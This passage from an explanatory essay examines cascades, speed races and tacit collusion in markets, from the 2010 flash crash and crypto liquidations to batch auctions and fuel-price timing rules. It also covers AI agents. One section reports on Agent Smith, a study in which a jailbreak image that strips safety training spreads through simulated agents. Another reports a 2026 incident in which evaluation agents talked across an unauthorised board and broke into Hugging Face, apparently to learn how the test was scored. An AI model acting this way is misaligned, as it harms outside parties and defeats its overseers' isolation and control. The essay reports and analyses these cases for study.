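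Kirilenko and colleagues make a narrower claim in the published version. They found no significant change in the second-by-second relationship between fast traders' holdings and prices when prices fell. The relationship did change for slower market makers, who also buy and sell continuously but trade much less.

The fast traders could still have contributed to the crash, because a cascade does not require anyone to behave unusually. They followed much the same rules on 5 May, when the market was calm, without visible harm. On 6 May they met an exceptionally large seller and few other buyers, so the same reactions moved the price more. Because k depends on the whole market, it can rise while every program's rule stays the same.

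CME Group objected to the emphasis on the fund, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge, amounted to 1.3% of the day's trading, and made up less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. That is a fair defence of the fund's motives but a weak argument about cause, because a sale can set off a crash even if it is a small share of total volume, when much of that volume consists of reactions to it. Kirilenko and colleagues estimate that in the minutes before the bottom, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors who were building theirs bought, several times what fast traders and market makers together were willing to hold.

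Researchers also disagree about how the fund sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately at the prices on offer. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues discuss, found that half of the fund's orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept the best price available. They suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down, so that buyers in one market no longer helped support prices in the other.

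In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini sell orders that day that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have contributed to the shortage of buyers, but they do not explain the circular trading or the rebound. Deception can start or strengthen a cascade even when the later steps involve no deception.

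### Price jumps within a second

If such loops are common, small ones should occur all the time. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued that they do. They searched millisecond price records for sudden jumps and concluded that markets had abruptly entered an "all-machine phase", in which many extreme events happen too quickly for people to intervene. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counts 18,520 such events in share prices between 2006 and 2011, or more than 3,000 a year. Events typical of the new phase lasted less than 650 milliseconds when the price fell and less than 950 when it rose.

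Machines were trading when these jumps occurred, but they were not necessarily reacting to one another. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, devised a way to check this from how the best available price moves. A share's price can fall by 1% in small steps, as many small orders follow one another within a second, or in one big step, when a single large order uses up all the buy orders near the current price. Only programs could manage the rapid series of small orders, but a person could place the large one.

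Braun and colleagues examined the S&P 500 shares that traded throughout 2007 and 2008. They found 5,529 events in which a share's price moved in one direction by at least 0.8% within two seconds and over at least ten trades. In 57% of the falls and 60% of the rises, a single order moved the best price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of the falls and 45% of the rises, a single order met the 0.8% criterion by itself.

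The number of waiting orders also mattered. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 of these events in 2008 and Apple shares only nine. Apple had orders waiting at nearly every price, while Goldman Sachs had many empty price levels, so a single order could move Goldman's price much further.

The data recorded times only to the nearest second, which is coarse for events that may last a few hundred milliseconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended the analysis to 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 2021, with times recorded in milliseconds and nanoseconds. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. About a third of the 2021 events (492) occurred on 28 January, during a rush to buy shares that other investors had bet against, and 444 of those were in American Airlines.

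Large price jumps in these years tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices had usually started widening before the event. Most events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when orders are sparse. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a lack of waiting orders drives the jumps more than rapid reactions do.

This is a strong objection to counting every sudden jump as a machine cascade. In a thin market, a single large order can move the price a long way without any other program reacting to it. But in about 40% of the events from 2007 and 2008, no single order moved the price by even 0.5%, which leaves room for chains of small orders. The market may also be thin because programs have just cancelled their orders in reaction to something else. Henrichs and colleagues did not have the complete order records that would show this,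 and they say such records would help.

The jumps usually did less damage than the 2010 flash crash, though many did not reverse. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost fully recovered after a single trade, while around 30% had recovered by less than a fifth even after many trades. Some of the jumps that did not reverse may have been justified.

### Forced selling in October 2025

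A more recent example of a feedback loop occurs on cryptocurrency exchanges, where many customers trade with borrowed money. If a customer's losses get too close to the amount they put in, the exchange's software sells the holding. This protects the exchange and its other customers from unpaid debts, but it also lowers the price, which can push the next customer over the limit, triggering another sale.

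Suppose that selling $10 million of a currency lowers its price by 0.1%, and that each 0.1% fall forces exchanges to sell another $8 million. Then k is 0.8, and sales total $50 million, including the first sale. If half of the buyers cancel their orders, the same sale lowers the price by 0.2%, k doubles to 1.6, and each round of forced selling is larger than the last.

After President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods on 10 October 2025, Bitcoin lost more than a tenth of its value within hours, and some smaller cryptocurrencies lost far more. CoinGlass, which collects data on cryptocurrency trading, counted more than 19 billion dollars of forced closures of trading positions within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It thought the true figure was probably higher because Binance, the largest exchange, publishes at most one forced closure per second.

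These totals don't show how much of the fall was a cascade, because the tariff announcement also gave people a reason to sell. Most forced closures followed rules that customers had accepted when they borrowed. Each customer's borrowing might have been sensible if others had borrowed less, but few could have known how many others would have to sell at the same price.

### Runs and contagion among AI agents

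*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, uses the 2010 flash crash as its main example of a feedback loop and describes other ways groups of AI agents can become unstable. Agents may get caught in cycles, like the sellers who keep undercutting each other. Their behaviour may be chaotic, so that tiny initial differences lead to very different results. A small change in conditions may suddenly shift the whole group from one pattern to another, as in Conitzer's experiments on networks. And when many agents learn at once, each keeps changing the conditions the others have adapted to.

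A bank run is one such sudden change. If a bank can't pay everyone at once, a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this mechanism in 1978 with a riot, and his example also applies to deposits. Suppose each of 100 agents withdraws once a certain number of others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on, so the first withdrawal triggers the rest in turn. If only the second agent is changed, so that it waits for two others, the run stops after one withdrawal. The two groups are almost identical, and someone who tested a sample of agents from each would expect them to behave the same way.

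Copies of one AI model would probably have similar thresholds, so they could withdraw almost all at once. If each of 100 agents withdraws once ten others have, the first nine withdrawals trigger no more, but the tenth makes the other 90 withdraw in a single round. A supervisor watching for a gradual rise in withdrawals would get no useful warning.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how easily AI agents start runs. The learning programs in Yang's currency experiments attacked more readily than people do. Language models look more cautious in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), in which Hansen and Lee repeated classic herding experiments with models as the traders. Each trader has private information about an asset and also sees market trends, so it can trust its own information or follow the crowd. The models relied more on their own information than people had, but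 instructions to maximise profit could make them herd when following others was profitable.

The difference is probably due largely to how the agents learn. Yang's programs learned by playing with one another, whereas the language models were already trained and mostly used the information they were given. Neither experiment tested the effect of faster decisions.

Harmful instructions can also spread from agent to agent. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that conversed in random pairs and could pass images to one another. They seeded one agent's memory with an image manipulated to make models ignore their safety training. Almost every agent was affected after 27 to 31 rounds. Reaching a million agents would have taken at least 20 rounds, even if every conversation had passed the image on and the number affected had doubled each time. At the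 delivery and retail agents' pace of one exchange every three seconds, 31 rounds take about a minute and a half.

The simulation was a near-ideal setting for contagion because all the agents ran on the same model, now an old one, and any agent could meet any other. A mixture of models, or a network in which each agent deals with only a few partners, would probably slow the spread. The spread would have died out if each agent had passed the image on to fewer than one other agent, on average, before deleting it.

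### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

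The agents kept cooperating with one another, but at the expense of a company outside the group, as colluding sellers do at the expense of buyers. The numbers alone don't show that it was a cascade. Agents may have joined because messages from others drew them in, in which case k was above 1 for at least part of the time. But agents with similar training and the same task may also respond to the same opportunity in the same way without influencing one another. Isolating the agents properly would prevent them from drawing one another in, but not from responding alike independently. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know whether agents that had read the board were more likely to join than agents that had not.

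OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

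## Races to be fastest and rules that slow agents down

A company can slow its agents down to have more time to notice what they are doing, but if it does so alone, it may lose business to rivals whose agents still respond immediately. Competition over speed can therefore itself be a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by being faster than the rest, but if they all pay to become faster, they end up in the same order as before, with less money.

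### One stale price

The clearest case is in financial markets, where most exchanges let traders buy and sell at any instant and process their messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that these two rules are enough to start a race to be fastest.

Suppose a trading firm offers 1,000 shares of a fund that follows the S&P 500 at $100.01 each. The price of the E-mini future then jumps in Chicago, and everyone who watches it can tell that the fund's shares are now worth $100.06. The seller's program sends a message to cancel the offer just as nine other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the seller's message arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times, the seller loses $50 to a firm that had no better information. To cover such losses, the seller widens the gap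 between its buying and selling prices at investors' expense, and it offers fewer shares.

Coming first is worth $50 to any of the ten firms, whether it gains that sum or avoids losing it. If all ten are equally fast, each has a one-in-ten chance of coming first, which is worth $5. Suppose a faster connection costs $3 per race. A firm that buys one while the others don't wins every race and keeps $47. If all ten buy one, each again has a one-in-ten chance, now worth $2 after the cost. If only one firm doesn't buy, it gets nothing. Buying is the better choice whatever the others do, though all ten would be better off if nobody bought. In the model by Budish and colleagues, investors ultimately pay for all this spending through the wider gap.

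In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Budish and colleagues measured how long the price of the largest S&P 500 fund stayed out of line with the E-mini. The median opportunity to profit lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed. Competition had raised the speed needed to capture that profit without reducing it much.

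Frequent races between the same firms don't easily lead to a truce, because rivals are slow to react. Each race is short, but when one firm builds a faster connection, its rivals may need months to match it. Firms also keep their methods secret, so nobody could easily check a promise to stay slow.

### How much the races cost

Ordinary trading records omit orders that arrive too late, so for years researchers could see who won a race but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained every message that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 shares in a major index, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

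The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Firms spend heavily to win these races, but in about 4% of them the exchange processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived slightly later than a rival's, because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

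The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.005%, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that ending them would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

They estimate the total for share trading worldwide at about $5 billion a year. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, which summarises the study, gives their range as $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how far apart two messages can arrive and still count as part of the same race. At 2020's higher trading volume, the central estimate is $6.5 billion. These figures are all extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange, so the London results deserve more confidence than the global total.

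### Bidding for a place in the next block

On some blockchains, traders compete for priority with money as well as speed. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) studied trading bots on Ethereum, where new blocks of transactions then appeared at random intervals averaging about 15 seconds. The miner who assembled a block usually put the transactions with the highest fees first, so bots that spotted the same opportunity for profit kept raising their fees until the block appeared.

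In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token for ten times its market price, apparently after misplacing a decimal point. A bot could make about $267 by buying the token at the market price and selling it to that person in a single transaction. Two bots competed for the trade, sending 85 bids in under 14 seconds and raising the fee rate about 350-fold. The miner used the bids that stood about five seconds into the contest, so the winner paid only about $5. The loser also paid a fee, because miners charge for failed attempts.

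Both bots would have kept more of the profit if they had bid less often. Daian and colleagues show how two bots could do this without an agreement. The bots take turns bidding at set times, each raising the fee by 12.5%, the smallest step the network's software allowed. Whichever bot bid last wins if the block arrives before the next turn. If one bot bids too early or too high, the other immediately bids so much that the prize is no longer worth winning.

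This is a grim trigger strategy within a single auction. It works because neither bot knows when the auction will end, so neither can plan to defect on the last turn. Over 15 seconds, the fee a little more than doubles with one raise every two seconds, but grows about 360-fold with one every 0.3 seconds. Daian and colleagues prove that taking turns is an equilibrium for values typical of Ethereum, though a bot can profit by breaking the pattern if punishment takes too long. The bots' restraint would reduce the fees miners receive.

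The evidence that real bots cooperated is mixed. Over time, most of them settled on raises of 12.5% or 15%, which Daian and colleagues interpret as moving towards the cooperative equilibrium. But a bot that only wants to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also choose the smallest raise. The bots' response times also fell and the number of raises per auction grew, which looks more like a race. Winners kept a median of 65% of the revenue, but many of them had faced no competition.

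Ethereum's network made each bot wait briefly between its own bids. In the model, if this wait is shorter than a bot's reaction lag, a rival that raises its bid blindly on a schedule can do better than the bot that watches and responds. When the wait is long compared with the lag, responding becomes worthwhile again. A rate limit can therefore give agents time to react to each other, which they need in order to collude.

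### The first offer received

AI agents could also start racing to be fastest if buyers accept whichever offer arrives first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some language-model agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays.

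Every model Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first proposal it received. Depending on the model and the type of business, customers' agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the leading models, so the bias depended on when an offer arrived rather than on search rank.

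The bias toward the first offer harms customers only when offers differ in quality, and there is some evidence that it did so in this market. Customers got worse deals when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The loss was 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them, though they did not test this explanation separately.

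If real buyers behaved this way, sellers would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better offers. A seller's agent that took 26 seconds to reason about an order, as o1 did on average in Li and Shirado's games, would lose nearly every sale to one that sent a standard quotation in two seconds. The models that acted as buyers are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The simulated buyers also had no chance to learn from bad purchases.

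The buyer creates this race and so can end it, whereas the race on stock exchanges depends on how a central computer processes orders. If a buying agent waits ten seconds, collects all the offers and then picks the best, sellers have no reason to answer in one second rather than nine.

### Auctions at fixed intervals

Budish and colleagues propose much the same solution for stock exchanges. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects all orders that arrive within an interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders. It then finds the single price at which supply meets demand and makes all the trades at that price.

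The seller with the stale offer at $100.01 now has until the end of the interval to cancel it. If it doesn't, the nine buyers have to outbid one another, and the price rises to about $100.06, which is what the shares are worth. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than the rest benefits only if the news arrives in a particular 10-microsecond stretch just before the interval closes. That happens about one time in 10,000, so almost no firm would dig a new cable to gain that advantage.

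The idea is older than their paper. In his lecture slides *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, Wellman (2016) recommends auctions once a second and traces the suggestion to his blog post of July 2009. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, which shows that such auctions are workable, but it then chose to move to continuous trading. Aquilina and colleagues calculated their estimated 17% saving from the cost of races under continuous trading, not from observing an exchange that switched.

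Batch auctions do much less to limit cascades. A disturbance that grows by 10% in each auction doubles every 0.7 seconds if there are ten auctions a second, and about every seven seconds if there is one. Even the slower rate is too fast for most people to work out what is happening. However, Budish and colleagues expect some gain in stability, because programs would have a fixed time to process prices and firms would have less reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed.

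The effect on collusion depends largely on what traders can see. The bots on Ethereum could take turns because each saw the other's bids before the auction ended. Daian and colleagues show that in a single sealed auction, where the bots couldn't respond to each other, each would offer almost the whole prize. They predicted that sealed bids would become the norm on blockchains whose blocks arrive at predictable times. Ethereum has had blocks at fixed 12-second intervals since 2022. But if the same few firms meet again a tenth of a second later and can see who bid what, they can punish each other in the next auction. To prevent this, an exchange would have to keep the bids sealed after the auction too, or at least hide the bidders' names.

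### Delaying some messages

An exchange can also keep continuous trading and add a small fixed delay, which traders call a speed bump. Delaying every message equally doesn't change the order in which messages arrive, so the same firm wins. The delay helps only if some actions are exempt from it. IEX, a US exchange, holds all incoming orders for 350 microseconds, but its own computer can adjust certain waiting orders to new prices elsewhere without delay, before a faster trader's order gets through.

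Other designs delay only the orders that accept a standing offer. The firm that made the offer can then cancel before any buyer reaches it. Since the usual winning margin is 5 to 10 microseconds, a delay of even 100 microseconds would reverse the result of most races in London.

A reasonable objection is that a seller that always gets a last look can advertise an attractive price and withdraw it whenever someone tries to accept. Investors would see better prices but might not be able to trade at them. Aquilina and colleagues list five proposals for speed bumps made between 2015 and 2019, for shares, futures and metals, and find no broad agreement among regulators on what, if anything, to do about the race. Their data show how long a delay would need to be, but not whether investors would gain from it.

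When shops set prices at different speeds, a fast seller can discourage slower ones from cutting prices. Slowing the fast seller to its rivals' pace would remove this advantage. But slowing one seller can also create a new inequality, as it did in the study by Byrne and colleagues, where petrol prices rose. A regulator would therefore need to know how fast each seller reacts before deciding whom to delay.

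### Halts and the rush before them

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. This breaks the chain of reactions in a cascade and can give people time to intervene, but it doesn't change who is fastest. The E-mini's price recovered after a five-second pause in 2010, which is encouraging evidence, though it might have recovered without the pause.

The main worry is that a trading halt that investors expect will speed up the selling it is meant to prevent. An investor who plans to sell this afternoon has reason to sell now if trading may soon stop. Each sale brings the halt closer and gives the next investor more reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the cascade model, k (the number of further reactions each reaction triggers) rises as the price approaches the limit.

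China's experience in January 2016 fits this description. Its new rules stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, after they had been in force for four trading days. The United States also stops share trading for 15 minutes when its main index falls 7%, but its next limit is 13%. The index fell 7% on four days in March 2020 and did not reach the 13% limit on any of them.

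The gap between the limits may explain part of the difference. After the first halt, Chinese investors were 2 percentage points away from losing access to the market for the day, while American investors were 6 points away from another short pause. But the two markets were reacting to different news, and bad news alone can push prices through a limit. These episodes show that the magnet effect is a plausible danger of badly spaced limits, but not how much of the selling it caused.

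Software agents could produce the same rush. Suppose an agent would normally withdraw its deposit after 40 others had, but knows that the platform freezes all withdrawals after 30. It now has to be among the first 30 to withdraw or risk being unable to leave. Hiding the limit from the agents would make this harder to plan, though copies of the same model might still guess similar limits.

The trigger also has to suit the market. A sudden fall in share prices may come from a feedback loop, but in shop prices it may come from a price war, which is good for buyers. A sales platform that froze prices whenever they fell quickly would protect colluding sellers from undercutting each other, which might otherwise end their collusion.

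### One price rise a day

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom showed in theory that less frequent reporting can help honest partners when their evidence is noisy. The same change may help sellers keep prices high. The best evidence comes from fuel stations, because several governments have limited when stations may change prices.

| Place | Increases | Cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, since 2001 | Once a day, all stations at the same time | Only at that same time |
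| Austria, since 2011 | Once a day, at noon | Any time |
| Germany, since 1 April 2026 | Once a day, at noon | Any time |

A day's delay does little to prevent collusion. In the earlier petrol station example, a price cut brings station A an extra €12 an hour until B matches it, and costs A €12 an hour afterwards. If B can't respond for a day, A gains €288 on the first day and loses it all by the end of the second. A station that expects to compete with its neighbour for years therefore has little to gain from cutting its price.

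In Western Australia, petrol stations must tell the government each afternoon what they will charge the next day, and the government publishes all the prices to help drivers compare them. Conjeaud and colleagues describe a long dispute between Australia's competition authority and academic researchers over the rule's effects. They report that most of the research points to higher prices and tacit collusion.

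In the best known of these studies, Byrne and de Roos (2019) examined 15 years of prices from Perth. Over about three years, the largest sellers, led by BP, used price experiments to establish a pattern in which prices jumped on the same day each week and were cut slightly on the days after. Their rivals came to follow it, and margins rose. The rule made the experiments easy to read, since every station held its price for a full day and everyone could see it. But the rule had been in force for most of a decade before the pattern took hold, so it seems to have made coordination easier without being enough to cause it.

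In 2009 Austria began allowing petrol stations to raise prices only at the start of business each day, and in 2011 it moved the permitted time to noon. Kurier's *Spritpreisverordnung verlängert* reports that the government extended the rule to the end of 2028, and that the economy minister partly credits it for fuel prices below the euro-area average. Petrol was 21.4 cents a litre cheaper than in Germany, but Swissinfo's *Preisanstieg an Österreich-Tankstellen nur noch dreimal pro Woche* attributes Austria's lower prices to its lower fuel tax. Comparing prices across countries with different taxes can't show how much the timing rule contributes.

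Austria adopted a stricter rule when oil prices rose during the Iran war. From 16 March 2026, stations could raise prices only at noon on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. According to Swissinfo, the restriction was limited to one month. On the first day, some stations raised prices by up to 14 cents a litre. Deutschlandfunk's *Benzinpreise* (2026) reports that Germany's economy minister declined to copy the stricter rule because stations that could raise prices only three times a week might add a large margin each time. Austria has since also used more direct measures. OTS's *Spritpreisbremse wird wie angekündigt bis Ende November verlängert* (2026), a government press release, announces that a fuel tax cut and a limit on companies' margins will be extended until the end of November.

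Germany's once-a-day rule gives a cleaner comparison, because thousands of stations had to change their behaviour on the same date. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), an early study by two German research institutes, estimates that the rule raised average petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents a litre. It finds no significant effect on diesel margins, though international diesel prices were very volatile at the time. *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule*, a summary by DICE, one of the two institutes, reports that small chains and independent stations raised their margins more than large chains did.

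The rule could raise margins in two ways, and neither requires any station to punish another. First, a station can cut a price that is too high a minute after noon but must wait a day to raise one that is too low, so it makes sense to start high. Second, sellers in an undercutting cycle each wait for another to raise its price first, and the rule gives them a set time when they can all raise prices together.

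The pattern of prices fits this account. The Bundeskartellamt's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a report by Germany's competition authority, finds that prices jump by about 7.3% at noon, lose almost 80% of that increase by six in the evening, and are lowest just before the next noon. Stations now change prices just under eight times a day on average, whereas some previously changed them up to 50 times. Drivers who know the pattern can fill up just before noon, so a whole-day average may overstate what some of them pay.

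The same report suggests a smaller rise in petrol margins than the institutes found. The authority estimates that in May and June stations earned about 1.9 cents a litre more on petrol, and 3.3 cents more on diesel, than in the first quarter. A temporary tax cut also applied in those months, and the figures don't separate its effect from the noon rule's. Together, the German results make it likely that the rule raised petrol margins somewhat, but the size of the increase is still uncertain.

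The authorities took some months to organise enforcement of such a rule. The Bundeskartellamt's *Kraftstoffpreise im Juli* reports that breaches declined from April to June and rose again in July. By October, the Bundeskartellamt's software detected breaches and forwarded them to the regional authorities automatically, according to its *Quartalsbericht der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe veröffentlicht* (2026). Stations already had to report every price change to a central database, and AI agents that trade through a platform would leave a similar record.

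The fuel rules also show that two of the remedies conflict. In Brown and MacKay's model of retailers that don't collude, the fast seller's advantage raises prices, and a common timetable removes that advantage. But a common timetable may also help all the sellers keep prices high, as it did for the learning programs that Conjeaud and colleagues simulated. Random update times avoid this second problem as long as sellers can't see each other's current prices.

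### Rules for AI agents

Most rules that slow AI agents down in late 2026 serve purposes other than preventing races to be fastest. Companies that sell access to language models limit how many requests a customer can make per minute, mainly to share out computing power. Higher-paying customers often get higher limits, so these caps can make speeds less equal. The caps also apply to each account separately, so a company with 500 copies of its agent may be able to get around them by spreading the copies over many accounts.

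Payment systems for agents deal with authority more than speed. Bansal and colleagues describe the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses digitally signed "mandates" to handle payments that agents initiate. A person who sets a spending limit in a mandate has done some of the deliberating in advance, so the agent can act at full speed within the limit. The arrangement does not slow a cascade among thousands of agents that each stay within their limits.

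Bansal and colleagues also recommend that people keep control of high-stakes transactions while agents assist them. This would give people time to check, but it brings back the collective action problem. A buyer who takes an hour to approve a purchase may find that another buyer's agent has already bought the item. If the platform made every buyer wait the same hour for purchases above a certain size, checking would not put anyone at a disadvantage.

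Wellman proposes public programs that would search markets for price differences to exploit, as private programs do, but report what they find instead of trading. Regulators could then see what fast agents were likely to do next, which would give people earlier warning without slowing anyone down. The slides present this as an idea and don't report a trial.

For language-model agents, there is better direct evidence of the problem than of the remedies. Bansal and colleagues measured the first-offer bias, but their published experiments did not make buyers wait for all the offers. Conjeaud and colleagues tested random update times, but only on simple learning programs that choose from a short list of prices. Batch auctions and trading halts have a longer record, but in markets of people and conventional trading software.

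*Magentic Marketplace* is open source, so other researchers could use it to compare buyers that accept at once with buyers that wait. To test whether waiting also helps sellers collude, they would need sellers that meet repeatedly, remember earlier rounds, and see one another's prices in some versions of the experiment but not others. In the published experiments, neither buyers nor sellers learned from earlier transactions, so sellers could not reward restraint or punish a price cut.
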